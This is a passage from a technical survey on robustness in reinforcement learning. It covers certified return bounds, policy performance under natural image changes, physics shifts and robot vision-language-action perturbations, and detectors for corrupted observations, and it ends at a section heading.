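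The remaining method is a tree search. At each state, the program uses the radii to list every action that an adversary with budget ε could induce. It follows all the branches, and the lowest return it finds is a lower bound. The environment must be deterministic, since otherwise one action could lead to many next states. The tree can also grow quickly, with two possible actions at each of 20 steps making about a million branches. The program saves work by cutting off branches and storing states it has explored.

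Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. RADIAL had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the strongest on Pong, so penalties that keep Q-values stable also help with smoothing. These policies worked with noise levels up to 1.0 on Freeway, but only about 0.01 to 0.03 was useful on Pong. The tree search on Pong gave non-zero guarantees only for small budgets. For some Freeway policies, the certified return equalled the return under an attack over a wide range of budgets, so the certificate could not have been higher.

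### Later return certificates

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean return directly, without going through separate targets. With added noise, a policy produces a probability distribution over episodes, and a perturbation shifts this distribution by a limited amount. ReCePS looks for the lowest mean return of any distribution within that limit. This problem has infinitely many unknowns, but ReCePS converts it into a convex problem with two. It solves the convex problem using 1,000 noisy episodes, then runs 10,000 more to obtain a bound with 99% confidence.

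On CartPole and Freeway, ReCePS gave higher bounds than policy smoothing at larger budgets, though its lead shrank as the noise increased. The lead presumably comes from how the two programs handle a limited sample of episodes, since better theory cannot explain it. If the distribution of returns is known exactly, no valid method that uses only this distribution can improve on policy smoothing. This is because the return in the one-step game could fall steadily as the first number rises, and a single shift by B would then lower the probability of reaching every target by exactly the amount in the formula.

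ReCePS also certifies budgets in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and budgets on the number of actions an adversary may replace. Its ℓ1 guarantee uses total-variation distance, but the printed formula gives a distance of 0.32 even without a perturbation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) proves a version that gives zero in that case, 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. With B = σ the distance is 0.38, so a 90% chance of winning is guaranteed only to stay at or above about 52%. Any perturbation within an ℓ1 budget is also within an ℓ2 budget of the same size, so the 61% guarantee from policy smoothing already applies.

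The main subject of their paper is risk. A mean return can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues certify an exponential utility instead:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

R is the return, E is the average over episodes, and β is a negative number. The further β is below zero, the more weight bad episodes get. A policy that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth has a mean return of 9. With β = −0.6, its utility is only 3.8, which is lower than that of a policy that always earns 5.

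The calculation extends ReCePS and assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Policy smoothing's proof shows that spreading a total ℓ2 budget over later steps cannot lower the worst-case bound further, so this assumption is not a serious restriction.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and compared their certified bounds. They set the noise level to 0.05 for Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for deciding when to repair a machine. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They also rose and then fell on the other tasks, both for certificates of the mean return and for certificates of a risk-averse utility.

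In the machine problem, a repair costs 2 if it comes in time and 5 if it comes too late. Risk-averse policies repair earlier, so a wrong reading is less likely to delay a needed repair. If β is too low, they repair so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

The advantage at large budgets may not mean that the policy resists perturbations. The budgets for Lunar Lander ran up to 1, which is 20 times the noise level. At a budget of just 0.2, policy smoothing's formula reduces a 90% chance of success to a bound of 0.3%. Beyond that point, a bound depends mostly on the worst noisy episodes, so a higher one may only mean that those episodes went better.

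### What noise costs in clean return

A certificate applies to the policy with noise added, and that noise can lower the return more than the attack it is meant to withstand. Sun and colleagues measured this loss for DQN policies on three Atari games and PPO policies on two simulated robots. The table gives the normalised clean return, then the lowest normalised return under their attacks. For the DQN policies, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.05.

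| Policy | No smoothing | Noise added after training | Trained for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.38 |
| DQN with RADIAL | 0.93 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| PPO | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.93 / 0.23 |
| PPO with SA penalty | 0.80 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| PPO with WocaR-RL | 0.90 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.53 |

Adding noise to an already trained DQN policy reduced its clean return by more than half and gave almost no protection. The noise hurt PPO policies less but also gave them little protection. Sun and colleagues present these figures as a failure of earlier smoothing methods in general, which is unfair as a judgment of policy smoothing because that method includes noise in training.

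Their two methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, also prepare the policy for noise. S-DQN puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of a trained Q-network. The denoiser learns to reconstruct the true observation and to make the Q-values accurate. When the policy is in use, S-DQN passes many noisy copies of the observation through both networks and chooses the action by a vote over the results. S-PPO computes an action for each of many noisy copies and uses the median, both during training and afterwards.

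Training for smoothing raised the return under attack in every row of the table, and raised it most when combined with a penalty. It usually preserved or improved the clean return, but with WocaR-RL the clean return fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

Smoothing with the median also bounds continuous actions. With a perturbation of length 0.5σ, the smoothed action must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the actions for noisy copies of the true observation. If those percentiles correspond to 40% and 55% of full braking force, the car will brake within that range. With a perturbation of length σ, the bounds widen to the 16th and 84th percentiles.

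Testing a smoothed policy requires an attack that accounts for the smoothing noise. On Freeway, an ordinary gradient attack lowered S-DQN's score only from 34.0 to 32.0. When the attack added the same kind of noise while searching for the perturbation, the score fell to 6.6. On RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under the ordinary attack and to zero under the adapted one. The certificates remain valid because they cover only much smaller perturbations.

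### Errors outside the certificate

Most robustness tests limit the change to each number in an observation separately, whereas the guarantee from Gaussian smoothing requires a limit on the total length of the perturbation. Converting the first limit into the second can require a lot of noise. The usual test for Hopper lets each of 11 normalised numbers change by up to 0.075, so the perturbation can have a length of 0.075 × √11 = 0.25 at one step and 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9 over 1,000 steps. To keep B equal to σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9, while the observations normally have a spread of about 1, so the policy would receive almost nothing but noise. Output bounds handle a limit on each number directly, but they certify only individual actions.

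Persistent sensor faults can also use up the budget. A constant error of 0.01σ in one number takes 10,000 steps to reach B = σ. If the error grows by 0.01σ each step, as in a drifting gyroscope, it reaches B = σ after about 31 steps. The guarantee weakens further from then on.

A return certificate also depends on the environment in which the developer ran the episodes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of noisy episodes in a simulator, but a worn motor reduces this to 60% on the real robot. With B = σ, the certificate computed from the simulator gives a lower bound of 61% on the success rate under attack, which is higher than the real robot's success rate without an attack. Using the real robot's 60% in the formula lowers the bound to 23%.

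## Robust policies outside the perturbations they were trained for

Most of the tests described so far used errors of the kind and size that the policy had trained for, but real errors can fall outside those limits. A camera can tilt, a lamp can change the colours in a scene, and a motor can weaken while every sensor still works. In experiments with errors outside the training limits, robust training has sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes left the policy performing worse than an ordinary one.

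### Natural changes to Atari images

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares ordinary DQN policies with policies from two robust methods, RADIAL and SA-DDQN (a version of SA-DQN). Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, but this report classes them as training penalties. Their usual perturbation budget for Atari games is one grey level per pixel.

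Korkmaz changed the game images in six ways that require no knowledge of the policy: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, perspective, blur, rotation and shifting. Many of the changes look slight to a person. In BankHeist, for example, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. Yet these changes far exceed the perturbation budget. When a white object on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by 255 grey levels.

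The table gives the impact of each change, which is the share of the attainable score that the policy loses. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score falls to the game's minimum.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
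| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shifting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost every change ruined every policy, so the penalties gave hardly any protection. But these figures do not show that ordinary policies are more robust. The three policies differ by less than 0.1 in every row except those for blur, where SA-DDQN did better than the ordinary policy in both games. Korkmaz used settings that had already ruined the ordinary policies, so the others could hardly do worse.

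The evidence that ordinary policies are more robust comes from a second test, where Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel reduced a defended policy's score almost to the minimum but barely affected the ordinary policy. If these numbers are grey levels, as their range suggests, the smallest is about three times the training budget. The ordinary policy also did better over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz concludes that penalties can make policies less robust to natural changes. The brightness result strongly supports this, but it comes from a few Atari policies, and the blur results suggest the opposite.

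### Where the sensitivity goes

An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), offers a possible explanation. It searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a policy's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, then split each perturbation into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. High frequencies correspond to fine detail and low frequencies to gradual changes across the image, with a uniform change of brightness at frequency zero. The perturbations found for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those found for ordinary policies, which suggests that the penalty had shifted the policies' sensitivity towards gradual changes.

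For example, suppose a network prefers braking to coasting by a margin of 2, and the margin depends on four neighbouring pixels with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1. An adversary that changes each pixel by one grey level in the worst direction moves the margin by 4 and reverses the decision. A uniform change in brightness has no effect because the weights cancel out. Now suppose a penalty changes all four weights to 0.25. The same adversary can move the margin by only 1, so it cannot reverse the decision. But the weights no longer cancel out, so dimming the image by more than 2 grey levels reverses it.

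This explanation fits the brightness test and SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which removes fine detail. But RADIAL did not resist blur in BankHeist, so the explanation may not hold for every penalty.

The 2021 study also measured each policy's sensitivity to individual pixels by setting each pixel to zero and recording how much value the policy lost by its own estimate. In Pong, sensitivity was about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 2,500 pixels for the ordinary policy and over four for the SA-DDQN policy. In Freeway, the ordinary policy's sensitive pixels lay where it plays the game, while the SA-DDQN policy's formed a regular grid across the image. The penalty therefore removed some weaknesses but created others, which a test limited to perturbations within the training budget could easily miss.

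### Changed physics, delays and combined shifts

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is the largest comparison of robust methods under changed conditions. Its main experiment shows whether robust methods in general still help as the environment becomes less like the one they were trained in. That experiment does not perturb observations, and RobustRLlib does not repeat the Atari tests.

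The main experiment covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard, under 220 perturbation configurations. The perturbations change gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, wind or the executed action, in tasks that include walking, moving objects, navigating mazes and driving. Half the configurations test algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator, and half test offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Each algorithm has five training seeds and 20 test episodes per configuration. Scores are normalised for each task, usually so that a random policy gets about 0 and a good reference policy 100.

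Chen and colleagues sorted the configurations into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity differed from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest. From the mildest level to the strongest, the scores of both robust and standard methods fell, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics between training episodes, shows why the lead might shrink. For the walking robots, its training range was 10% either side of normal, so the mildest level lay at the edge of that range and the others lay outside it.

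Part of the advantage comes from the robust methods' base algorithms. Comparing each method with its own base algorithm gives smaller gains. Three methods gained 5.5 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.3): ATLA, ATLA combined with memory and the SA penalty, and a method that reduces reliance on misleading correlations. None of them trained on changed physics, so this is some evidence that robustness to one kind of disturbance can carry over to another. But both versions of ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and the extra training may explain part of their gain.

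Observation perturbations appear in a separate set of 44 configurations, all on Hopper. ATLA-SA-PPO, Chen and colleagues' name for the combination of ATLA, memory and the SA penalty, was the best online method under both observation and action shifts. Its lead on observations is to be expected, because the policy had trained against a learned adversary with a budget of 0.075 and the tests used three kinds of random noise and the MAD attack at budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. Its lead on action shifts, which included a constant offset on every motor, is more informative because ATLA-SA-PPO does not train on such errors. Domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed physics and delayed actions. The kind of shift a method targets is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to where it will do well.

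The strongest methods did much worse when several conditions changed together. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and the best offline method, RORL, on two tasks with combinations of shifts from earlier robotics projects. Both methods fell below half their normal score. On Hopper, the combination included altered friction, mass and motor strength, sideways pushes, noisy torques and a delay of one or two control steps. The delay was only 8 to 16 milliseconds, but timing errors alone reduced the score by about two thirds. On the other task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, the mass of the arm's parts ranged from 3% to 32 times normal, so a large drop there is less surprising.

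A policy can also achieve a high task score under unfamiliar conditions while behaving unsafely. In a test where a simulated arm opened a drawer, a domain-randomised PPO policy matched the 99.6% success rate of a method designed for safety. But the PPO policy exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the safer method stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

### Robot policies that follow instructions

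A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models are policies in the sense used here, but most of them, including OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and SmolVLA, learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward. Some models, such as RIPT-VLA, are then trained further by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward for completing the task.

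Reinforcement learning alone does not make these models robust. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated tasks such as picking up a named object and putting it somewhere. The table gives success rates in per cent for RIPT-VLA and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 97.5 |
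| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 58.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 87.9 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 73.8 |

RIPT-VLA was about as fragile as OpenVLA-OFT under every change. A second camera on the robot's wrist improved robustness far more than reinforcement learning did. Its close view is less affected by the room's lighting, and the viewpoint test moved only the other camera.

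*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two penalties to the reinforcement learning stage. One is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the action with respect to the observation, which makes actions less sensitive to small changes in the input. The other limits how far the average action moves between updates. The gradient penalty measures only the slope at the current observation, whereas the SA penalty searches a set of nearby observations. The slope can be zero even when a larger error would change the action. For example, the braking car's original policy has zero slope at 19 m because it brakes at full force just above and below that distance, but a reading of 21 m stops it from braking.

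The theoretical guarantee for the penalty is also weak for long episodes, because its bound on the loss contains a factor of Lᴴ, where L limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart and H is the number of steps. With L = 1.1 and H = 100, this factor is about 13,800.

RobustVLA improved success rates only slightly under observation perturbations. Averaged over five changes to the camera images, it succeeded in 82.5% of episodes, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA and 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. The improvement over RIPT-VLA came mainly from rotated images (82.6% compared with 79.0%) and shifted ones (42.1% compared with 39.5%). A version that increased the noise as training progressed did no better on this test, but it reached 82.1% when rotation and noisy actions occurred together, compared with 78.2% for RIPT-VLA and 69.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Both the penalties and the gradual increase in noise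 therefore seem to help with combined disturbances, but most of the improvement over imitation learning (OpenVLA-OFT) also appeared with ordinary reinforcement learning (RIPT-VLA).

Imitation models can also be trained on perturbed inputs. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models first on increasingly perturbed instructions and images, then on clean data. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 47.0% to 51.3% under the image perturbations used in training, but only from 68.56% to 68.63% under image perturbations kept out of training.

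The second comparison is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because there was little room for improvement. The changes left out of training were four kinds of time-varying noise, and the original model's success rate under them was less than 2 points below its clean rate of 70.3%. The results for instructions are more informative. Success rose by 21 points under the kinds of altered wording used in training and by 11 points under other kinds, so roughly half the benefit carried over.

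Which of two policies is more robust can depend on the disturbance. Xie and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method, STRONG-VLA, with another called RobustVLA, which appears unrelated to the RobustVLA described above. This RobustVLA trains with stronger noise than STRONG-VLA. Under Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 60.9% of episodes when fine-tuned with RobustVLA and 1.0% with STRONG-VLA. Under altered colours, it succeeded in 38.1% with RobustVLA and 69.3% with STRONG-VLA.

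The robot policy in Chen and colleagues' blur test was also an imitation model, without any robust training. They fine-tuned π0.5, a later version of π0, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept only 0.33 of its normal performance in the blur test, but 0.95 under the largest change in gravity. These scores measure how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration in a simulator, so they do not translate directly into a success rate.

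### The cost of ignoring an input

Training a policy to ignore an input can make it robust to changes in that input. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found an example while defending robot policies against changes in lighting. They searched for the colour, brightness, height and beam angle of a spotlight that would disrupt SmolVLA most. In simulation, SmolVLA's success rate was between 58% and 89% without the spotlight, depending on the set of tasks. The worst spotlight reduced it to zero, and randomly chosen spotlights reduced it to between 8% and 22%.

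The usual remedy is to train on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. On one set of tasks, a model retrained this way succeeded in 89.8% of episodes under normal lighting and 93.2% under the worst spotlight. However, it had learned to work without colour. When Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the images, the retrained model still succeeded in 90.5% of episodes, while the original model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%.

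This did little harm on most of the simulated tasks, because they rarely require a robot to tell objects apart by colour alone. Watanabe and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot arm, asking for either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal lighting, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained model in 48.8%, which is about the rate expected from picking a ball at random. In 90% of its failures, the retrained model grasped the wrong ball.

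The cause was the training data, in which each image kept its recorded action while its hue changed at random. A red ball could appear blue even though the instruction still asked for the red one. Hue no longer helped predict the right action, so the model stopped using it. Watanabe and colleagues therefore kept hue fixed and varied only the other properties. The resulting SmolVLA model succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal lighting and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change helped π0.5 much less, with success rates of 51.3% and 55.0%. That model often picked the wrong colour even without a defence, so it had less colour discrimination to preserve.

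A model can also ignore an input even if it has had no robust training. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, so Fei and colleagues tested it with blank instructions. On one set of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task. The model would therefore appear robust in a test that only reworded the instructions.

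A useful robustness test therefore needs some cases where the input changes but the right action stays the same, and others where the right action changes too and the policy has to respond. The usual perturbation-budget tests for Atari games and simulated robots measure the first kind directly. They measure the second only through clean return (the return on unperturbed observations), which reveals a lost ability only if the test tasks depend on it.

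### The limits of a training budget

A training budget covers observation errors up to a given size, whatever their cause. Suppose the braking car has trained with a budget of 2 m and the gap to the vehicle ahead closes by 1.5 m per step. If its range finder is one step late, the reading is 1.5 m too long, which is within the budget. A two-step delay produces an error of 3 m, which exceeds it. A one-step delay and a constant error of 1 m are each within the budget, but if both make the gap look longer, the total error is 2.5 m. A policy that passes separate tests for delay and bias can therefore fail when the two errors occur together.

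No observation budget covers worn brakes, because they make the car stop too late even when the reading is correct. ATLA-SA-PPO's results on Hopper suggest that robust training may still help with some faults of this kind, but developers can find out only by testing.

A larger perturbation budget often doesn't help with images. To cover a one-pixel shift of a high-contrast scene, the limit on each pixel's change would have to be almost the full range from black to white. Training with so large a budget would teach the policy little except to ignore the camera. Developers who expect shifts, rotations or new lighting have to train on each kind of change separately and check that it leaves the right action unchanged. For other changes, they can use a detector for unfamiliar conditions or a program that restores corrupted images. They should also test an undefended policy under the same changes,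 because without that comparison the result of Korkmaz's brightness test would have looked like an ordinary failure.

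## Detecting a bad observation from a single step

External detectors need no perturbation budget. The simplest ones check each step separately. Some score the observation, and others score the policy's response to it, such as the activity inside its network or the actions it chooses. Each kind misses errors that the other can catch.

### From normal data to an alarm

Most detectors follow the same procedure:

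1. Run the finished policy under normal conditions and record its observations, internal activity or actions.
2. Fit a model to these recordings that gives each new step a score, with higher scores for more unusual steps.
3. Score further normal episodes and set a threshold that only a tolerated share of steps exceeds.
4. Raise an alarm in operation whenever the score passes the threshold.

The threshold needs its own episodes. A model usually fits the data it was built from better than new data, so reusing that data would set the threshold too low. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors, using 30 episodes to fit each one and 20 others to set its threshold. They set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of the normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm, or roughly 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

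One of the simplest scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation x lies from the average, relative to how the normal data vary:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the normal observations and Σ is their covariance. Suppose a car measures the gap ahead with a radar and a camera, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.98. If both are one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, d² is 100, although neither reading would be unusual alone.

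Applied to raw observations, this distance averaged an AUROC of 0.827 in the November comparison, which covered six environments and four kinds of fault. It did well on the simulated robot Humanoid (0.959) and poorly on the swinging two-link arm Acrobot (0.645). A threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal steps would also have flagged 38.5% of normal ones.

Scores can also drift during a normal episode, for instance as a spacecraft nears the ground. Mittag and colleagues measured this in their July 2026 benchmark by checking how well each score separated the late steps of normal landings from the early ones. Without drift, the AUROC would be 0.5, but for five of eight detectors it was between 0.64 and 0.68. With a single threshold, this drift concentrates false alarms in one phase of the task. One remedy is to compare each score with normal scores from the same time step. In the November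 tests, this made one detector raise the alarm an average of 16 steps earlier.

### Distance between internal features

A policy's network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer computes the action. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to these features instead of the pixels. They grouped the normal recordings by the action chosen and computed a mean μ_c and a covariance Σ_c for each action c. If f(s) stands for the features, the score is the squared distance to the nearest group:

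M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

In the main tests, they first compressed the features to 50 numbers. If the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance to a frame's own group follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. A 5% false-alarm rate then corresponds to a threshold of 67.5, so setting the threshold requires no further normal data.

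A few bad frames in the recordings can distort the means and covariances. The robust variant therefore estimates them from the most tightly clustered subset of a given size, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

The researchers tested both versions with PPO policies for six Atari games. Half of the test frames were abnormal, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives the percentage accuracy for two games, first for the plain distance and then for the robust variant. The attacks used the gradient to push the policy towards its least likely action.

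| Abnormal frames | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker random noise (standard deviation 0.02 for Breakout, 0.15 for Asterix) | 51.6 / 63.2 | 50.3 / 84.9 |
| Stronger random noise (0.04 and 0.2) | 63.3 / 88.5 | 58.5 / 94.9 |
| Attack of up to 0.001 per pixel | 88.3 / 90.8 | 88.3 / 93.8 |
| Attack of up to 0.01 per pixel | 95.3 / 92.6 | 91.2 / 94.3 |
| Frames from the other game in this table | 50.4 / 90.6 | 50.1 / 95.0 |
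| Frames from Space Invaders | 50.3 / 89.0 | 49.4 / 46.4 |

The plain distance caught most attacks, even when they changed each pixel by only a quarter of a grey level, but it did no better than guessing on frames from a different game. The robust variant caught most of these frames too, but it failed when Space Invaders frames appeared in Asterix.

Part of the robust variant's lead probably comes from a higher false-alarm rate. On the racing game Enduro, it had the same 95.9% accuracy for five of the six kinds of abnormal frame, most likely because it caught all of them and also flagged about 8% of normal frames. Setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate instead of 5% hardly changed the result. The plain distance reached 99.4% on the Enduro attacks, so it must have flagged at most 1.2% of normal frames. The robust variant therefore seems to have exceeded the 5% target, while the plain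 distance stayed well below it.

Both errors have plausible explanations. The chi-squared threshold does not account for the score using the nearest group, which can only make distances shorter. The robust variant estimates spread from its most tightly clustered data, so other normal frames tend to look too distant. A threshold set using separate normal episodes would correct for both.

The robust variant also gave only partial protection against bad recordings. When attacked frames made up 10% of the recordings for Breakout, it was still 91% accurate against attacks of 0.01, compared with 82% for the plain distance. But when Asterix frames made up 1% of the recordings, its accuracy on Asterix frames fell from 88% to 48%.

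### Departures from normal driving

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used the activity of every hidden layer. Their PPO policy drove a simulated car on a motorway, using the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to choose whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, so each step produced a list z of 512 activations.

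They fitted eleven standard anomaly detectors to 500 such lists from normal driving. One of them, for example, uses the distance to the kth nearest normal list:

score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

An attack then forced the car to brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. Eight of the eleven detectors had an AUROC that rounded to 1.00 for all three attacks, and the lowest AUROC was 0.90. The robust Mahalanobis distance, which had done best on Atari, was the second weakest at 0.94, so a detector's rank in one task is a poor guide to its rank in another.

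These AUROC figures apply only to the largest perturbation tested, which had a Euclidean length of 3. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of that length could move nine inputs across their whole range. Such large errors should be easier to detect than the tiny ones in the Atari tests.

### Actions on the real and the predicted frame

Visual foresight, the 2017 method that compares the policy's response to the received frame with its response to a predicted one, can catch an error that would look normal in isolation. Let x be the received frame and x̂ the frame predicted from earlier frames and actions. The score is

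D = Σₐ |π(a | x) − π(a | x̂)|

which is twice the total-variation distance used in training penalties. If the policy would brake with probability 0.9 on the predicted frame but 0.2 on the received one, and would otherwise coast, D is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

Lin and colleagues trained the prediction model on a million frames for each of five Atari games. They then attacked DQN policies at a random half of the steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.003. Visual foresight generally did better than three detectors designed for single images, one of which used an autoencoder. The comparison counted an attack only if it changed the action, which suits a detection score based on actions but leaves out perturbations that did no immediate harm. Detection also depended heavily on prediction quality. In Pong, detectors with more accurate prediction models did better.

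A weakness of the method is that an attacker can also perturb the earlier frames the model uses for its prediction. Lin and colleagues expected this to have little effect because the perturbations target the policy, not the prediction model. They also argued that an attacker who started earlier to fool the model would be easier to detect.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found, however, that visual foresight was much less effective against attacks that compute one perturbation and reuse it on every frame. Without a defence, perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel reduced a DQN policy's score in Pong from 21 to about −20. Visual foresight restored the score to 21 when the attack computed a new perturbation for each frame, but against the four attacks that reused one, the scores were 0.7, 0.4, −19.7 and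 −21.

A likely reason is that a perturbation present in every earlier frame also appears in the predicted one. The policy then responds to both frames in the same wrong way, and D stays small. The same problem occurs with the braking car when its previous reading was also 2 m too long. None of these attacks was designed to evade visual foresight, so an attacker could defeat the detector without knowing about it.

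Without an attack, visual foresight lowered the average score in Freeway from 34 to 32, probably because false alarms made the policy act on imperfect predictions.

### Unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues proposed AD³, a detector that uses only the agent's actions. In normal play, some actions tend to follow others. An attack often disrupts this pattern, even if every frame looks normal.

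AD³ first uses 12 normal episodes to estimate how often each action follows each other action. It makes the same estimate for the current episode and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a car normally brakes after 5% of the steps on which it coasted, but does so after 50% of them in the current episode. For steps that follow coasting, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.83

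Another 24 normal episodes set the threshold, at a percentile between the 90th and the 100th.

A single action gives little information about a distribution, so AD³ cannot decide from one step. It ignores the first 60 to 400 steps of an episode, depending on the game, and then requires the divergence to stay high for most of a window of 40 to 200 steps.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ on three games, each with three kinds of policy and five attacks. They reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacked episodes that raise an alarm. Both were perfect in all 15 combinations for Pong and in 12 of 15 for Freeway. In the other three, recall was between 0.5 and 0.8 because the attack changed too few actions. Detection was harder in Breakout because an attacked game could end after only 112 steps. With a DQN policy in Breakout, precision was 0.7 for four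 attacks and 0.2 for the fifth.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. Each figure comes from only ten episodes, and the researchers chose the settings that gave the best combination of precision and recall. The threshold came from normal play, but the choice of settings depended on examples of attacks, because measuring recall requires attacked episodes.

An attacker could evade AD³ by perturbing fewer steps. Tekgul and colleagues reply that this would make the attack less effective. But Lin, Hong and colleagues had shown in 2017 that well-timed attacks on a quarter of the steps could do as much damage as attacks on every step.

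### Why small attacks and large natural changes look different

A tiny attack can change the policy's features more than much larger random noise does. A common Atari input consists of four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose one feature adds up half of these numbers and subtracts the other half. An attack that moves every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the feature will raise it by about 28. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 mostly cancels out, so it typically changes the feature by only 0.02 × √28,224, or about 3.4.

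The noise therefore changes the average pixel far more than the attack does, but its effect on this feature is about eight times smaller. A score based on the size of the pixel changes would detect the noise more easily than the attack, and a score based on the feature would do the reverse, which matches the results for the plain Mahalanobis distance on Breakout.

As in the earlier four-pixel example, brightening the whole image does not change this feature, so a detector that scores only the feature would not raise an alarm. This is useful if the policy still acts correctly, since an alarm would cause a needless stop. But features can also look normal when the policy acts incorrectly. Training a network on one game does not require it to keep information that would distinguish that game from another, so a frame from another game can produce ordinary features and an ordinary but meaningless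 action.

Neither approach works well when a wrong observation would be normal at another moment. If the car's range finder reads 60 m when the true gap is 19 m, the reading, the features and the decision to keep driving all match normal operation on an open road. Comparing the reading with a prediction could still reveal the error.

Delayed observations are similarly hard to detect. In the July benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the spacecraft's recorded observations were up to ten steps old. Each had been correct a moment earlier, so single observations showed almost no sign of the delay. Even the best of the eight detectors, which compared each new state with a prediction, had an AUROC of only 0.697. The plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.981 when the observations instead jumped to an unfamiliar range.

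### How per-step false alarms add up

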